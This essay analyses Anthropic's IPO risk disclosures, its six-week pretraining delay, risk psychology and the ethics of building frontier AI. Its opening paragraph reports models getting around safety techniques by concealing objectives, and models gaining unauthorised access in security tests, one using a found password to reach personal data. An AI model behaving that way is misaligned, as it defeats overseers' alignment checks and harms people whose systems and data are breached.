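Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan notes that the company acknowledged this concern among its own staff. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make its measurements of their alignment less reliable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four models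 had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. Nobody expects Quantinuum's quantum computers to wipe out humanity, yet the company's risk factors run to 50,400 words. Anthropic's run to 69,800, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it first sold shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors for Anthropic and 38 for SpaceX.

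Electric aircraft makers warn their investors about much more ordinary problems. BETA's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists its dependence on outside suppliers for materials and parts, and possible changes in export laws. In an announcement of its results, Joby named risks involving the launch of its air taxi service, the growth of the market and its ability to build enough aircraft. The battery maker CATL has listed similar risks in its annual reports, such as tougher competition and changes in raw material prices.

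We would expect this difference if AI were an extinction threat and aircraft and batteries weren't, but also if every company warned investors about whatever people were already discussing. A maker of CFCs in 1960 would not have mentioned the ozone layer, so a company's silence shows only that its lawyers didn't see a risk to the business.

Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers can cover an air crash because they can estimate the maximum damage from the number of seats and what is on the ground. Anthropic was telling investors that nobody can make such an estimate for AI. This is far from a prediction of extinction, since a very large cyberattack could also cost more than insurers can pay.

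People who read Anthropic's prospectus closely disagree about whether it uses fear to sell shares. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways the company's main selling point, because it presents itself as the responsible choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains instead that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

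Both could be right. Anthropic sells carefulness, and business customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or damage their files, whether or not they believe in extinction. If extinction attracted buyers, Anthropic would presumably have written more about it in the document it prepared for them. In September The State of AI, an industry website, had predicted that the company would describe Hubinger's fear in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic largely did, though it also stated the existential risk outright. It warned that its business could suffer if AI progressed beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

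Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing does little for everyone else and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to the public. This is a sensible complaint about the law, because the catastrophe described to shareholders could also kill people who own no shares.

### What the warnings have cost

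Whether a company gives anything up is a better test of its sincerity than what it says. Anthropic has refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could drive away customers however the courts decide. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a further warning that the company's position on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. Anthropic has given something up, but its refusal was about surveillance and weapons, so it is better evidence of the company's principles than of what it believes about extinction.

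The training delay bears more directly on extinction. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described this as a follow-up to his September call for slower development. Amodei said the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

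In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, so when training starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers learned in the meantime.

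They expected more from another of Amodei's commitments, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. According to the project's model, keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

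A delay can be expensive for the company and still do little for safety. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, or by 47%. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later moment would be lower by about:

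1 − 1 ÷ 1.47^(6/13) ≈ 16%

The true loss is probably much smaller, because existing models still sell and improve. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so the company had commercial reasons for part of the work. Still, few companies would choose to fall six weeks behind just before selling shares. The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, but very weak evidence that they have made anyone much safer.

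Some evidence points the other way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which the company presents as necessary to keep up with its rivals. Hubinger fears this process most. According to Rijo, Anthropic said in its amended filing of 2 November that it might soon meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. So the company delayed one step of a process that it regards as dangerous but is otherwise pursuing as its main business.

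### Why some dangers frighten people more

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why the public fears some technologies much more than others. In a 1979 study with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. They ranked nuclear power first. Professional risk experts ranked it 20th, because they judged risk mostly by how many people each one killed a year. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd.

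In 1987 Slovic described a map of 81 hazards, based on how people rated 18 of their characteristics. Two groups of characteristics, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of the pattern. Dread is high for dangers that seem uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high for dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered most, and the more of it a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more they wanted governments to restrict it.

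Electric aircraft are new, but people understand crashes and fires and can choose not to fly. AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could hurt people who never agreed to use them, in ways those people can't foresee, so Slovic's findings predict that the public will fear them whatever the actual risk.

Americans seem to fear AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, included in Our World in Data's comparison of surveys, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But people can be concerned without expecting extinction, and Axios points out that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

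People dread dangers that are uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, and an extinction threat has both features, so the fear is not only psychological. The people Slovic surveyed overestimated the risk of nuclear power relative to the number of people it had killed, but judging by yearly deaths would also have put the risk of nuclear war at zero in every year since 1945. His findings are most useful as a reason not to treat polls as evidence about the technology. They don't explain why a superforecaster or an AI researcher, working through the arguments, would rank AI above nuclear weapons.

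### Should people who believe this build it?

If Hubinger is right, his employer is helping to build something with more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction equals 820 million expected deaths. Coxon thought the right response was to leave and say so. City AM reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said publicly in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and carry on partly because of commercial pressure.

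Amodei answers that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. Several other companies and countries can build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. By staying at the front of the field, he says, Anthropic can develop safety methods that others copy, attract staff who care about safety and shame its rivals into doing better, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits, such as new medicines. He writes that "we would stop" if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

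He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the chance of disaster is 12% if a careful company stays out. If it joins, its safety methods spread and reduce the risk by a quarter, to 9%. But one more competitor leaves everyone less time for testing. If that raises the risk by a third, it returns to 12%, and joining has made no difference. Nobody knows either fraction. The people who have to guess them own shares in the company, so they have a strong reason to overestimate the benefit of its safety methods and underestimate the harm from added competition.

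The industry's history isn't encouraging on this point. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to control the most powerful AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Both times, people who worried about a race added another competitor to it. Safety research probably benefited too. Amodei says companies usually become much more interested in one of Anthropic's practices after a recruit turns them down and cites it as the reason. But companies can all believe they are more careful than the rest, even though most of them must be wrong.

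Lifland and the AI Futures Project reject the claim that Amodei's plan could make the risk very small. They think making it that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. They accept part of Amodei's argument about rivals, because if China refused and kept racing, they would resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing.

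Even if Anthropic reduces the total risk, another objection is that most of the people who bear it never agreed to it. Before BETA can carry paying passengers in an aircraft, it has to complete thousands of inspections, tests and analyses, and the Federal Aviation Administration verifies the results. Its own engineers' belief that the flights are worthwhile isn't enough. Amodei now proposes something similar for AI, with compulsory testing and a government power to block training or release. This is a better answer than asking people to trust the company, but it is only a proposal, and Anthropic is building AI in the meantime.

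Rotblat faced the same argument about rivals during the Second World War. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. He was the only scientist to quit for that reason. If Amodei changed his mind and kept his promise to stop, thousands of people would have to abandon their work, which almost nobody did at Los Alamos, and they would have far more money to lose.

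The biologists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria stopped working toward it, but no company's revenue depended on the work, and nobody else was close to making the bacteria first.
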